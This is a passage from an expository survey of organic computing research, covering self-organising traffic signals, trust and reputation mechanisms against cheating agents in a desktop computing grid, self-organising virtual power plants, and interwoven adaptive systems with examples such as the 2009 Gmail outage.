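When a road is too full for signals to help much, signs can send some drivers another way. In 2011 the group published a decentralised form of route guidance for Organic Traffic Control. The junctions can supply the information it needs because they already estimate the delay for each turning movement. Suppose drivers can reach a stadium through junction B or junction C. It takes two minutes to reach B, including the wait at the lights, and B reports another six minutes from there. The figures for C are three and four minutes, so the sign recommends C.

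If every driver follows the sign, the road through C may fill up, and the next update will then send everyone through B, just as the sensors in the forest network all switched relays at once. A test of route guidance therefore has to vary the share of drivers who follow the signs, because a method that works when a tenth of them do may fail when nearly all do.

When an accident blocks a road, a green wave leading to that road brings vehicles to the end of the queue more quickly. In *Incident-Aware Distributed Signal Systems in Self-Organised Traffic Control Systems*, Tomforde, Ohl and Thomsen therefore connect incident detection with the choice of green waves.

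A common way to detect a blockage is to compare two detectors on the same road. An accident between them might raise the share of time that vehicles cover the upstream detector from 20 to 60 per cent, and lower it from 20 to 5 per cent at the downstream one. But on city streets, every red light produces a similar pattern for part of each cycle, so the data have to cover whole cycles, which slows detection. A useful evaluation reports the share of incidents detected, the number of false alarms per day and the time to detection, because a more sensitive threshold detects more incidents but also raises more false alarms.

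### Comparison with other adaptive signals

Traffic lights that adapt to demand existed long before Organic Traffic Control. The table summarises Prothmann's account of the main systems as of 2011.

| System | Where the decisions are made | How it adapts | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCOOT | Control centre | Changes phases, cycle and offsets by a few seconds at a time | Many installations worldwide |
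| SCATS | Regional computers, with adjustments at each junction | Selects from stored plans and offsets, and adjusts the cycle to demand | Many installations, mainly in Australia |
| OPAC | Each junction | Plans a short time ahead, without a fixed cycle | Reported gains over simpler detector-based control |
| BALANCE and MOTION | Control centre, with adjustments at each junction | Search for better timings for the whole network every few minutes | Field tests in German cities, with shorter travel times |
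| Organic Traffic Control | Each junction, with an optional regional manager | Reuses learned rules and searches for new plans | Simulations |

Organic Traffic Control searches for signal plans with evolutionary algorithms, as BALANCE and MOTION already did, but it also remembers plans that worked in earlier situations and coordinates junctions without a control centre. Its green waves still depend on a common cycle. Warberg and colleagues distinguish such systems from more flexible ones, such as OPAC, that decide phase by phase. A flexible system avoids the long common cycle that cancelled out the time savings in Prothmann's grid, but its lights are harder for people to predict.

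Prothmann's experiments don't show whether his system is better than these rivals, because he compared it only with fixed-time plans and with other versions of itself. He also didn't calibrate his models against measured driving behaviour. He justified this by saying he wanted to test adaptation and learning, not to build the best controller for a particular junction. That is reasonable for a thesis, but a city couldn't rely on the exact percentages. He discussed what a real installation would need, including extra detectors and a small computer at each junction, but did not run a field trial.

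Much of the newer research on signal control uses deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from rewards when to change the lights. XCS also learns from rewards, but the main difference is that it stores what it learns as rules. An engineer can read a rule that links a range of flows to a signal plan, and delete it if it looks wrong. A neural network can use more detailed data, such as the position of every approaching vehicle, but is much harder to inspect. Both methods usually do their early learning in a simulator, so they can fail if real drivers behave differently from simulated ones.

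Percentages from separate studies don't show which approach is better. A reduction of 20 per cent compared with an outdated timetable may be worth less than 5 per cent compared with a well-tuned adaptive system. A fair comparison would test every controller with the same detectors, minimum green times and traffic, and include unexpected events such as a closed road or a failed detector. It would also report the longest waits, including those of pedestrians, which the average vehicle delay in the Hamburg tests doesn't show.

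## Using trust to manage components that serve their own interests

The junctions in Organic Traffic Control can rely on the figures they exchange because one city owns them all and they run the same program. In open systems, by contrast, the parts belong to different people and can join or leave at any time. Kantert (2018), in *Guided Self-Organisation in Open Distributed Systems*, treats each part as a black box that a supervisor can't inspect or reprogram and that will cheat whenever cheating helps its owner. The threat of punishment has little effect, because a part can leave before it is punished and return under a new name.

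In SETI@home, volunteers lend their computers to search radio signals from space for signs of intelligence, and receive only recognition in return. Even so, *Pipelined Algorithms to Detect Cheating in Long-Term Grid Computations* (2009) notes that such projects have to deal with participants who want credit for work they haven't done.

### Six facets of trust

OC-Trust, a research unit funded by the DFG, studied how engineers can build trust into organic computing systems. *Seminal Projects* lists its initiators as Elisabeth André, Jörg Hähner, Christian Müller-Schloer, Wolfgang Reif and Theo Ungerer. In *Trustworthy Organic Computing Systems*, Steghöfer, Kiefhaber and colleagues (2010) divide trust into six facets:

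- Functional correctness means that the system meets its specification as long as nothing unexpected disturbs it.
- Safety means that it can't harm its users, itself or its surroundings.
- Security means that nobody can read or change data, or act for someone else, without permission.
- Reliability means that it stays available for a specified time despite disturbances or partial failures.
- Credibility means that a partner is able and willing to cooperate as desired, and that the system communicates openly with its users.
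- Usability means that people can operate it efficiently and keep control of it.

Engineers need different evidence for each facet of trust. A proof can establish functional correctness before a system runs, as in the production cell, but credibility has to come from experience. Trust also depends on the task. People may trust a doctor with a diagnosis but not with a car repair. A single trust value can hide these differences. For example, a computer that is often offline and one that sometimes returns false results might have the same score, but partners need to check only the second one's answers.

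### Computers that work for one another

The group's main test case for credibility was the Trusted Desktop Grid, in which computers calculate jobs for one another. On each computer, a program called an agent acts for the owner. It divides a job into independent work units, asks other agents to calculate them, and decides which requests to accept in return. An agent measures its benefit by the speed-up,

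σ = time needed alone / time needed with help.

Suppose a job has ten work units that each take an hour. One computer needs ten hours. If ten computers take one unit each and the last result arrives after 75 minutes, the speed-up is 8. If one of them takes five hours, the speed-up falls to 2, because the job isn't finished until the last result arrives. An unreliable computer can therefore greatly reduce the speed-up without cheating. Agents leave the grid if their speed-up falls below 1.

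Kantert simulated several kinds of agent. Adaptive agents cooperate with others that have a good enough reputation, and become choosier when they are busy. Free-riders submit jobs but refuse all requests. "Egoists" accept requests but return fake results. "Cunning" agents cooperate until they have a good reputation, exploit it until it drops, and then cooperate again. Altruistic agents accept every job, including jobs from agents that cheat.

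### From ratings to a decision

After each interaction, agents rate each other between −1 and 1. They give good ratings for finished work and bad ones for refused or cancelled work. An agent that receives a request from a stranger asks peers it trusts for their ratings of the stranger and combines them into a reputation.

A simple average of the ratings has an odd effect. An agent with three ratings of 1 has an average of 1. If it then does three less important jobs and earns 0.5 for each, its average falls to 0.75, so an agent that wants to protect its reputation should refuse them. Kantert avoids this by storing one weight for good ratings, P, and another for bad ones, N. A new rating r changes them as follows:

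- Good rating: P ← aP + (1 − a)r and N ← aN
- Bad rating: P ← aP and N ← aN + (1 − a)|r|

The reputation is τ = (P − N)/(P + N). The constant a, typically between 0.95 and 0.999, determines how slowly old ratings lose influence.

Suppose agent B asks agent A to calculate a work unit. A doesn't know B, but the ratings from its peers give P = 0.6 and N = 0.2, so B's reputation is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. A prefers partners with a reputation above 0.45, so it accepts. It considers those between 0 and 0.45 only if it finds nobody better, and refuses the rest. Later, B refuses a job from A and gets a rating of −0.8. With a = 0.95, P becomes 0.57 and N becomes 0.19 + 0.04 = 0.23. B's reputation falls to 0.34/0.80 = 0.425, so A will now work with B only if it finds nobody better.

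Eight such refusals in a row would push B's reputation below zero. With a = 0.999, it would take 406 refusals. Designing agents to overlook occasional mistakes therefore also gives free-riders more time.

### Communities that can skip checks

Agents that keep choosing one another in this way form what Kantert calls an implicit trust community. It has no membership list, so each agent has to discover every cheat for itself. *Trusted Community* (Klejnowski, Bernard and colleagues, 2013) proposes a more formal organisation with members and an elected manager.

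At first, the agents work separately and rate one another. They form a community only if they trust one another and each expects to benefit. Once enough agents expect a benefit, they negotiate over membership and elect a manager. According to *A Trust-Based Approach for Volunteer-Based Distributed Computing* (2021), they can base their choice on trust, reputation or availability.

The manager invites promising outsiders, delegates tasks, and watches for members that stop cooperating once admitted, which it can expel. It must also keep the honest members satisfied, because each departure leaves fewer partners and more administrative work for the others, which may then leave too. The manager is an ordinary agent with its own jobs, so other members take over work for it in return.

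Membership in a community mainly reduces the work of checking results. Outside a community, an agent may have three computers calculate each work unit and accept the majority result. Members can trust one another with a single calculation per unit, so ten units require ten calculations instead of 30. Repeating each unit with a 10% probability would raise this to about 11, and would expose a member that always faked its results after ten units on average.

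Klejnowski and colleagues describe the design and how it could be evaluated, but don't report speed-ups with and without communities. Kantert's grid experiments don't supply these figures either, because they compare different norms.

Kantert's simulations of film rendering show that trust can reduce the amount of checking needed. They compared his system with BURP, a volunteer project that has a fixed number of computers render each frame. Without attackers, Kantert's system needed fewer copies of each frame and raised throughput by about 90 per cent. It also kept nearly all results correct when colluding attackers made up as much as half of the agents. Above that share, BURP did slightly better.

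### When honest agents stop trusting one another

Ratings can also destroy cooperation. When a large group of free-riders joins the grid, honest agents soon refuse to work for them. The free-riders respond with bad ratings, which lower the honest agents' reputations. Other honest agents then refuse to work for those agents too, and get bad ratings in turn. The result is a trust breakdown, in which every agent works only for itself. Kantert, Edenhofer and colleagues (2015) expected recovery to take a long time in *Defending Autonomous Agents Against Attacks in Multi-Agent Systems Using Norms*, but Kantert's thesis says that systems usually don't recover by themselves.

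Overload can have a similar effect even when no agent cheats. Suppose an honest agent can calculate four work units an hour but receives eight requests. It completes four and refuses four. If all ratings have the same strength, its reputation tends towards zero even though it has worked the whole time.

A single agent can't tell whether it has met a few bad partners or the whole grid is breaking down. In Kantert's design, the agents therefore elect a Norm Manager, an observer/controller for the whole system. The Norm Manager uses the trust relationships between agents and treats the agents themselves as black boxes (Kantert, Scharf and colleagues, 2014, *Implementing an Adaptive Higher Level Observer in Trusted Desktop Grid*).

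The observer counts how many agents have a reputation above 0.5, between 0 and 0.5, and below 0. A large middle group suggests that newcomers have arrived or an attack has begun. If most agents have a reputation below 0, a breakdown is likely. The observer also looks for clusters of agents that trust one another. When free-riders cause a breakdown, honest agents may still form such a cluster, because many of the bad ratings they receive come from the free-riders. This clue is probably weaker during overload, when honest agents give one another bad ratings.

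The controller can't give orders, so it changes norms. A norm specifies what an agent should do in a certain situation and what the agent gains or loses by complying or not. In the grid, these are changes in reputation, which the agents apply through their ratings. By default, an agent gains reputation for finishing a job and loses some for refusing one, unless the requester's reputation is below a threshold.

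During an attack, the controller can raise this threshold so that honest agents can refuse suspicious requests without losing reputation. To handle overload, Kantert suggests limiting how much work agents may submit relative to how much they do for others. An overloaded agent accused of refusing work can defend itself by naming the agents it is working for. He generally prefers rewards to penalties, because a penalty that most agents incur can itself cause a breakdown.

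*Enduring Institutions and Self-Organising Trust-Adaptive Systems for an Open Grid Computing Infrastructure* also explores lasting institutions as a remedy. Much of this thinking comes from Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources without ruining them. Her principles include letting members help make the rules, settling disputes cheaply and starting with mild penalties. Kantert found that the earlier trust communities followed most of her principles but did little to graduate penalties or give members influence over the rules.

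### Newcomers and fresh identities

A newcomer has no record, so the grid gives it a small positive reputation. Without this, honest newcomers would struggle to find partners. But a cheat can use up this reputation, then rejoin under another name to get a new one.

Kantert's reputation formula adds another risk. If P and N both start at zero, a single good rating, however small, gives a reputation of 1. A designer can prevent this by starting both above zero or requiring a minimum number of ratings.

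Kantert and colleagues tested the higher threshold on a grid of 200 adaptive agents joined by 100 newcomers, all of one kind. They raised the threshold above the newcomers' starting reputation as soon as the newcomers arrived, and ran each test 1,000 times. The table gives the average number of time steps until the grid integrated the honest newcomers, or until the cheats no longer gained any speed-up. One job takes 1,600 steps.

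| Newcomers | Low load, usual threshold | Low load, higher threshold | Normal load, usual threshold | Normal load, higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive agents (integration) | 6,837 | 18,375 | 6,722 | 8,946 |
| Free-riders (isolation) | Not within 145,000 | 8,038 | 8,842 | 1,931 |
| Egoists (isolation) | 41,178 | 1,600 | 3,034 | 1,609 |

The higher threshold stops cheats sooner but delays honest newcomers, by 33 per cent under normal load and 169 per cent under low load. Kantert therefore wants the controller to raise it only during an attack. Free-riders survive longest when load is low, probably because idle agents are less selective about which agents they work for.

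The average isolation times for egoists are misleading. Under low load, the standard deviation is 64,102 steps, which is more than the average. Both figures are consistent with the grid isolating the egoists after one job in about 72 per cent of runs and never isolating them in the other 28 per cent. Under normal load, the same calculation gives failures to isolate them in about 1 per cent of runs. The norm therefore helped against egoists mainly by preventing these failures, since isolation was already quick in the other runs.

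These tests measure how quickly attackers lose their advantage, but they don't show whether a new norm can restore cooperation after a breakdown.

### Good conduct followed by betrayal

Cunning agents are harder to stop because they keep their reputation just high enough to find partners. Kantert added 50 of them to 100 adaptive agents, making them a third of the grid, and ran each version 100 times for 300,000 steps. The adaptive agents' average speed-up fell from 11.74 without an attack to 5.29 with one. The Norm Manager recognised the cunning agents after about 25,000 steps on average, but Kantert always introduced the new norm at step 100,000 to keep the comparison fair. The norm let agents refuse requests from partners with inconsistent ratings.

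With this norm, the average speed-up was 6.75. That figure includes the first 100,000 steps, so the speed-up afterwards must have been about 7.5. The norm therefore restored about a third of the speed-up lost to the attack. By the end, the cunning agents were worse off than if they had worked alone.

However, the measure of consistency adds nothing to reputation. Let g be the share of good ratings and b the share of bad ones, weighted by their strength, so that g + b = 1 and τ = g − b. Kantert's formula for consistency is equivalent to

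κ = 1 − g(1 − τ)² − b(1 + τ)².

Replacing g with (1 + τ)/2 and b with (1 − τ)/2 reduces this to κ = τ², so consistency is the square of reputation. Kantert requires a consistency above 0.8, which for an agent with a positive reputation means a reputation above 0.89. The norm therefore worked by raising the reputation an agent needed, and a cunning agent that kept its reputation at 0.9 or above would have passed.

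The same rule could also hurt honest agents. If all ratings have the same strength, an agent that completes 94 of 100 requests and refuses six because it is busy has a reputation of 0.88, so others may refuse its jobs without penalty. A better test for betrayal would use the order of the ratings, for example by comparing an agent's last 20 ratings with the 20 before them.

### Letting excluded partners back in

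Agents also need a way to detect when a former cheat or a broken machine has become reliable again. Kantert tested this in a simulated sensor network where attackers dropped messages they were supposed to pass on. With ordinary routing, only about 30 per cent of messages arrived during the attack. When the sensors rated their neighbours by the share of messages that arrived, they found other routes, and the delivery rate recovered to more than 95 per cent.

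After the attack ended, the sensors kept using these detours, which took about 107 transmissions per round, compared with 80 before. Kantert then let them send one or two test messages through a better-placed neighbour they had stopped using. If all the test messages arrived, the neighbour got a good rating and the sensors could use it regularly again. This brought transmissions back to about 80 per round. The sensors ran these tests only when delivery was stable, so they lost few messages to neighbours that were still dropping them.

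### Collusion and the choice of manager

Colluding agents can give one another good ratings for work they never did. If honest agents give a cheat 10 ratings of −1 and its accomplices give it 30 ratings of 1, its reputation is (30 − 10)/40 = 0.5, ignoring the fading of old ratings. The cheat can then join a trust community, where members no longer check one another's results.

The Norm Manager looks for such groups in the network of trust relationships, where colluders trust one another but few outsiders trust them. An honest community that works mostly among its own members can look much the same, so the observer has to compare how each group is connected to the rest of the grid. In 2015, Kantert and colleagues put the limit for this analysis at about 50,000 agents, because the computing time for some of the measures grew with the square of the number of agents.

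The grid can keep running if the Norm Manager fails, and the agents can elect another. A dishonest manager would be more dangerous than a missing one, since it could change the norms to favour its accomplices. If agents vote for candidates with a high reputation, colluders can win the election with fake ratings. Requiring each candidate to have support from several separate clusters would make this harder, though not if the colluders can create enough identities to form their own clusters.

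## Grouping power plants that organise themselves

An electricity grid has to match supply and demand at every moment, whereas a late result in the Trusted Desktop Grid only delays a job. Utilities balance the grid mainly by setting the output of large power stations for each quarter of an hour. Small plants feed in whatever they produce, and the large ones make up the difference, which gets harder as the number of small plants grows. Bavaria alone had more than 420,000 of them, as Steghöfer, Anders and colleagues note in *A System of Systems Approach to the Evolutionary Transformation of Power Management Systems* (2013).

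The residual load is the electricity demand that remains after subtracting wind and solar output. If consumers need 10 MW and wind and sun supply 4 MW, controllable plants such as gas, biofuel and hydro have to supply the other 6 MW. These plants can change their output only gradually, so they need schedules in advance, based on forecasts that may be wrong. In the worst case, the effort of computing these schedules grows as 2^(n·H), where n is the number of plants and H is the number of intervals to plan. With four intervals, each additional plant multiplies the effort by 16.

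### Groups inside groups

*Structuring and Controlling Distributed Power Sources by Autonomous Virtual Power Plants* (Anders, Siefert and colleagues, 2010) proposed dividing the scheduling of power plants among groups called autonomous virtual power plants. Each group's software schedules its members using forecasts from the plants and consumers, and the level above treats the group as a single large plant. If the residual load is 60 MW, the top level might assign 30, 20 and 10 MW to three groups, and each group would then divide its share among its members.

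A group can also contain other groups. If a group takes longer than a set limit to collect data, compute schedules and send them out, it splits its members into at least two subgroups. If scheduling becomes quick enough to fall below a second, lower limit, a group can dissolve and hand its plants to the group above, which then has more plants to choose from. The designer should leave a gap between the two limits, or a group might keep splitting and merging.

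Within a group, a central solver can compute the best schedule from a model of every member. Alternatively, the group can hold an auction. It announces how much demand is still uncovered over the next hour, the plants offer an output and a price, and the group accepts the best offers and repeats the process for the remaining demand. An auction lets owners keep their plants' limits private, which may be in their interest because a plant known to be able to run at half power may have to do so.

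### Why groups should resemble one another

Each group should mix different types of power plant, whereas clustering algorithms normally put similar things together. Suppose four wind farms may each fall 1 MW short of their forecast, and four biogas plants can each add 1 MW. If each type forms its own group, the wind group may be 4 MW short and unable to correct it. If the plants instead form two groups with two of each type, each group may be 2 MW short, but its biogas plants can supply the missing 2 MW.

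Steghöfer and colleagues therefore want every group to have a similar mix of energy sources and of reliable and unreliable plants. Mixing works less well if all the forecasts fail together. When the wind drops across the region, every group is short of power at once, so each needs enough spare capacity to cover its own shortfall.

Finding a good division is difficult, since even 20 plants can form groups in about 52 trillion ways. The Augsburg researchers use an algorithm called SPADA, which improves the groups through local decisions without a central computer. The first division involves many changes, but when a plant later becomes less reliable or demand shifts, usually only a few groups have to exchange members.

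Steghöfer and colleagues report that SPADA's results were within 10 per cent of those from a particle swarm optimiser, which moves many candidate solutions towards the best ones found so far. The optimiser doesn't guarantee the best division either, so SPADA's results could be more than 10 per cent from the optimum.

### Turning past errors into scenarios

A group can correct a forecast by its average past error. This is the simplest use of a trust value, but an average can hide what actually happens. In *Trust-Based Scenarios* (Anders, Siefert and colleagues, 2014), a forecast that is always 1 MW too high has the same trust value as one that is sometimes 2 MW too high and sometimes 2 MW too low. (For the averages to match, it must be too high in 75 per cent of cases. The paper has the percentages the wrong way round.)

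The paper's remedy is to keep whole sequences of errors. It sorts each error into a range, such as 1 to 3 MW too high, and counts how often each sequence of ranges has occurred. Each sequence becomes a scenario, with its frequency as the probability. The paper's example uses five past forecasts, each covering three intervals. The table applies their errors to a new forecast of 8 MW in every interval, using the middle of each range.

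| Past load compared with forecast | Probability | Residual load in the new scenario |
|---|---|---|
| As forecast, then 2 MW lower, then 2 MW lower | 40% | 8, 6, 6 MW |
| As forecast, then 2 MW lower, then 4 MW higher | 20% | 8, 6, 12 MW |
| 2 MW higher, then 4 MW higher, then 4 MW higher | 20% | 10, 12, 12 MW |
| 2 MW higher, then as forecast, then 2 MW lower | 20% | 10, 8, 6 MW |

A single trust value would average all 15 errors and correct the forecast to about 8.3 MW in every interval. But the load in the third interval is either 6 or 12 MW in every scenario. After 10 and 12 MW in the first two intervals, the group should expect 12 MW again. After 8 and 6 MW, there is a two-in-three chance of 6 MW and a one-in-three chance of 12 MW, so the group needs plants that can add 6 MW within one interval.

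Anders and colleagues report that scenarios significantly improved predictions in a simulated power system. However, the method needs a lot of data. An eight-hour forecast has 32 intervals, so even with only four error ranges there are about 18 quintillion possible sequences. Hardly any two past forecasts would match, and almost every one would become its own scenario. Wider ranges or a shorter forecast would make matches more likely but give less detail.

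### What a summary leaves out

A group that bids for a share of the load has to summarise what its members can supply. *Cooperative Resource Allocation in Open Systems of Systems* (Anders, Schiendorfer and colleagues, 2015) begins with the possible outputs. Suppose one plant can run at 1 to 4 MW, another can run at 7 to 10 MW, and each can also be switched off. Together they can supply 0, 1 to 4, or 7 to 14 MW. A summary of "0 to 14 MW" would wrongly include 5 MW.

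The speed of change is harder to summarise. An example adapted from the same article has two plants with a combined output of 140 kW:

- Plant A runs at 95 kW. Its range is 50 to 100 kW, and it can change by 25 kW per interval.
- Plant B runs at 45 kW. Its range is 40 to 100 kW, and it can change by 10 kW per interval.

Plant A can add only 5 kW before it reaches its maximum, so the group can reach at most 155 kW in the next interval, less than the 175 kW that the two rates alone would allow. If both plants were running at 70 kW, the total would also be 140 kW, but the group could reach 175 kW. The current total alone therefore doesn't determine how much the group can produce in the next interval.

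Anders and colleagues instead calculate the lowest and highest possible output for each coming interval from the plants' current states. Here, the range is 110 to 155 kW in the first interval, and the maximum is 165 kW in the second. Some schedules within these limits are still impossible. For example, the group cannot produce 110 kW and then 165 kW, because after dropping to 110 kW it can reach only 145 kW one interval later.

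The researchers therefore add a rule that limits each step, so that a group at 140 kW can never plan more than 155 kW for the next interval. They say this correctly excludes the schedule 140, 140, 175 kW, but the group could carry it out by shifting 10 kW from plant A to plant B in each of the first two intervals. The plants would then be at 75 and 65 kW, and could rise to 100 and 75 kW. The rule therefore excludes some schedules the group could carry out, as well as some it could not.

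If a group promises more power than it can supply, it sends a correction to the level above, which tries to find the missing power elsewhere and reduces the group's payment.

When owners don't disclose their plants' limits, the group can estimate them from past outputs and offers. In a test with 20 plants, the estimates for biofuel plants were more than 94 per cent accurate after one simulated day. For hydro plants, the accuracy was about 20 per cent for the minimum output and under 3 per cent for the rate of change. Hydro was the cheapest source, so those plants nearly always ran at full power and the group had little data on how they ran at other levels. The poor estimates made no noticeable difference to cost or balance in this small test, but they could matter if the group has to reduce hydro output quickly.

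### Speed, balance and cost

The main comparison used 173 simulated hydro, biofuel and gas plants modelled on Bavarian data. Together they had to meet a residual load derived from real demand and weather data for one day, divided into 96 intervals of 15 minutes. Anders and colleagues ran each version 200 times, assuming perfect forecasts and truthful reports from the plants. Each pair of figures in the table gives the result for the central solver first and the auction second. The deviation is the gap between supply and demand, summed over all 96 intervals.

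| Levels | Average plants per group | Computing time (seconds) | Deviation (kW) | Cost (euro cents per kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no subgroups) | 173 | 13.61 / 0.23 | 0 / 2 | 10.32 / 10.32 |
| 2 | 14.2 | 0.41 / 0.37 | 0 / 7 | 11.22 / 11.46 |
| 3 | 6.6 | 0.41 / 0.51 | 927 / 81 | 12.07 / 12.69 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 0.47 / 0.74 | 2,905 / 141 | 12.71 / 12.69 |

Adding one level of groups made the central solver about 33 times faster and raised the cost by 9 per cent. Further levels saved no time and worsened the cost and the balance. With five levels, the solver missed the demand by an average of 30 kW per interval. Since the forecasts were perfect, this error came from dividing and summarising the system. The auction kept the error much smaller because the groups could report shortfalls and redistribute them.

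These results only weakly support nested groups, because the auction without subgroups was faster than any hierarchy and as cheap as the best central solution. Even the slowest version took less than 14 seconds, which is short compared with a 15-minute interval. On a real network, sending offers back and forth would add time to the auction, which needed about four rounds.

Steghöfer and colleagues had earlier simulated 435 plants, and nested groups reduced the scheduling time from 3.6 to 0.5 seconds. Here too, scheduling was easily fast enough with or without groups. Groups may well become necessary with hundreds of thousands of plants, but neither simulation included nearly that many.

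### A plant that breaks its promises

Another test added wrong forecasts and a misreporting plant to a single group of 20 plants. The residual load ranged from 1,342 to 2,157 kW over four days. The misreporting plant could supply up to 450 kW. At full power it delivered 30 per cent less than reported, and later 10 per cent less, but at half power it delivered the reported amount.

Supply and demand differed by 84 kW on average without trust values and by 16 kW with them. The group gave the misreporting plant about half as much work as an identical honest one, which kept it near the output at which it was accurate. After the plant changed its behaviour, the group needed about 20 intervals, or five hours, to adjust, and during that time the group's corrected expectations were less accurate than the plant's own promises.

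The improvement is large partly because the errors were easy to learn. The demand forecasts for the next interval were wrong by a nearly constant amount, about 50 kW in one direction or 100 kW in the other, and the error switched direction only three times in four days. Real weather errors are less regular. The test also used average errors instead of the scenarios described above. Anders and colleagues left using those scenarios in the auction for future work.

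The misreporting plant followed a fixed script, but a real owner could study the payment rule. A plant is paid its price for the amount it promised, minus a penalty for each kilowatt-hour it misses by. The penalty is the plant's own price or the group's average price, whichever is higher. Suppose a plant charges 12 cents per kWh, which is above the average, promises 100 kWh and delivers 90. It receives 1,200 − 120 = 1,080 cents, the same as if it had promised 90. Such a plant loses only trust by promising too much, which matters little to an owner who plans to leave.

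### What a real grid would add

The 2015 model includes limits for the plants but none for the power lines. A schedule can therefore balance supply and demand perfectly and still send 4 MW through a line built for 3 MW. The model also omits the time plants need to start up.

Quarter-hour schedules can't correct imbalances that arise within seconds, so the Augsburg researchers proposed that every controllable plant adjust its output when the grid's frequency changes. In simulations, one such method followed a realistic load curve closely even without schedules. Another, in which the plants did not coordinate, sometimes oscillated.

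Steghöfer and colleagues acknowledged that the grid of 2013 lacked the necessary measuring equipment, and that many of the required changes were legal and political. For example, the European Energy Exchange had a minimum contract size of 100 kW, which excluded small producers. They proposed internal markets where small plants could trade, but left the detailed design for later. Their results on scheduling and group formation come from simulations, which don't show how owners would respond to the rules or how the software would handle lost messages.

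Commercial virtual power plants were operating in several countries in 2025 and 2026, including Germany, the United States and Australia. Typically, a company signs contracts with the owners of batteries, solar panels or other equipment, controls the equipment remotely and sells the combined output or the reduction in demand. This resembles the centrally controlled kind that Steghöfer and colleagues wanted to go beyond. The company decides who belongs to the group and usually aims to earn money on the market rather than to give each group a balanced mix.

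The success of these businesses shows that companies can coordinate many small devices, but it isn't evidence for groups that form and split by themselves. A field trial could test such groups by randomly assigning one company's equipment to central control or self-organised groups, then comparing costs and imbalances, including on days when the forecasts fail.

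## Connecting adaptive systems that were built separately

One research group designed all the virtual power plants in the simulations above, so their software was compatible from the start. In practice, adaptive systems from different makers and owners often influence one another even though nobody planned it. Researchers call these interwoven systems.

Tomforde, Rudolph and colleagues (2016) point out in *An Organic Computing Perspective on Self-Improving System Interweaving at Runtime* that systems interact through the physical world and through people as well as through data links. For example, a navigation service may send drivers down a side street. The traffic lights there detect the extra cars and give them more green time. The street becomes faster, so the service sends even more drivers, although the two programs never exchange a message.

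Interwoven systems differ from what engineers call "systems of systems", which somebody has usually joined for a known purpose. Interwoven systems can arise by accident or in an emergency, and there may be no authority over all of them. The formal definition by Tomforde and colleagues is less clear, because it also requires as many parts as possible to have software for managing their mutual influences. They propose this software as the remedy, and the failures they describe happened in systems without it.

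### How sensible rules shut down Gmail

On 24 February 2009, Google's email service was unavailable for about 150 minutes. Google was carrying out routine maintenance in one of its European data centres. Other centres normally take over the accounts without users noticing. This time, the takeover routine tried to keep data geographically close to its owners, which overloaded one data centre after another and caused each to shut down.

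Handing over a closed data centre's accounts, keeping data near its owner and shutting down an overloaded centre are all sensible rules, but together they can stop a whole service. Suppose five centres can each serve 100 million accounts and each serves 70 million. If one closes and the other four share its accounts equally, each serves 87.5 million. If all the accounts go to the nearest centre instead, it has to serve 140 million and shuts down. The next centre then has to serve 210 million and shuts down too. This continues until every centre has shut down, even though the four centres left after the first closure had enough capacity for everyone.

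A Skype outage in 2007 involved systems from two companies. A Windows update made a huge number of computers restart at about the same time. Skype's network relied on its users' computers, so it lost capacity just as those computers all tried to log in again. The service was down for about two days.

### Why nobody can test the combination beforehand

Even a few systems can have too many joint configurations to test. The ten cameras, for example, have about 577 billion. If ten owners each update their system once a month, the combination changes every three days on average, so even a complete test would soon be out of date. The owners may also keep their software secret, and some of the systems may not exist yet when the others go into service.

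The problem is organizational as well as technical. In Germany, companies that win a contract for regional trains usually set up a new subsidiary, which runs the service for 10 to 15 years. Each subsidiary has its own operations department, and the network operator has to coordinate with all of them on the same tracks.

Eckl (2018), in *Organic Computing as Chance for Interwoven Systems*, notes that interwoven systems can never go completely offline, so engineers can't stop everything for a test. A maker can still test its own system against simulated neighbours that fail or behave badly, but this covers only the neighbours the maker anticipates.

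### Integration as a continuing task

Tomforde, Rudolph and colleagues treat integration as a continuing process, whereas it is normally a project that ends when the parts work together. They take this idea partly from research on large space systems. *Organic Computing in the Spotlight* defines self-integration as a process in which a system decides its own role among other systems and adapts its behaviour and its relations to them. A workshop series on self-improving system integration has been held yearly since 2014.

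The 2016 paper extends the observer/controller architecture for this purpose. Its components cover five tasks:

1. Discover the others. Shared communication software keeps an up-to-date list of systems that might matter, for example by broadcasting a request for replies.
2. Model their influence. The observer looks for hidden effects of other systems on its own system's performance, and the controller keeps a model of how each of them is likely to behave.
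3. Decide what to share. Each system publishes a description of its abilities and current state in a vocabulary that the others can process.
4. Adapt. The controller changes its own system's settings or chooses different partners, partly on the basis of trust values.
5. Monitor the result. The observer measures performance after each change and logs it.

The proposal describes a design but includes no experiments. Its weakest point may be the first task, discovery, which finds only systems that reply. For example, Skype's software would probably not have listed the Windows update service as a neighbour.

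### Detecting a hidden influence

Researchers have tested methods for the second task more thoroughly. *A Mutual Influence Detection Algorithm for Systems with Local Performance Measurement* (Rudolph, Tomforde and colleagues, 2015) introduced a method in which each system treats the others as black boxes. Each system records its settings and reward at every time step. The systems exchange their settings, and each tests whether another's settings help explain its own rewards.

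Rudolph, Tomforde and Hähner (2019), in *On the Detection of Mutual Influences and Their Consideration in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of two robots and a heavy box. Each robot can push or pull, and the box moves forward only if both push. If they choose at random, A succeeds half the time when B pushes and never when B pulls. The mutual information between B's choice and A's success is therefore 0.31 bits.

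In a short record, an irrelevant robot can also score above zero by chance. The researchers therefore simulated a third robot that made the same kinds of choices but had no effect on the box. After 40 steps, robot B scored higher than this dummy in all 100 runs, with all but one of the measures they tried.

A two-man saw is harder, because one robot has to push while the other pulls. Robot A succeeds half the time whatever B does, so the mutual information between B's choice and A's success is zero. A can detect B's influence only if it sorts the record by its own choice. In the steps when A pushed, B's choice completely determines success, which gives 1 bit. The method ranked B above the dummy in only 30 to 50 per cent of runs without sorting, but in almost every run after 30 steps with it.

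The choice of measure also affects which relationships can be found. The ordinary correlation coefficient is quick to compute but finds only linear relationships. Mutual information can find any kind, but it is harder to estimate for continuous settings such as angles.

Once a system has found an influential setting, it adds that setting to the inputs of its learning algorithm. A camera with 12 pan angles (left and right), 3 tilt angles (up and down) and 2 zoom levels has 72 possible settings. If its learner also considers a neighbour's pan angle, it must distinguish 72 × 12 = 864 situations. Including all the settings of two neighbours would give 72 × 72 × 72 = 373,248 situations, far too many to learn quickly, so the system uses the test to choose which settings to include.

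### Cameras that need each other

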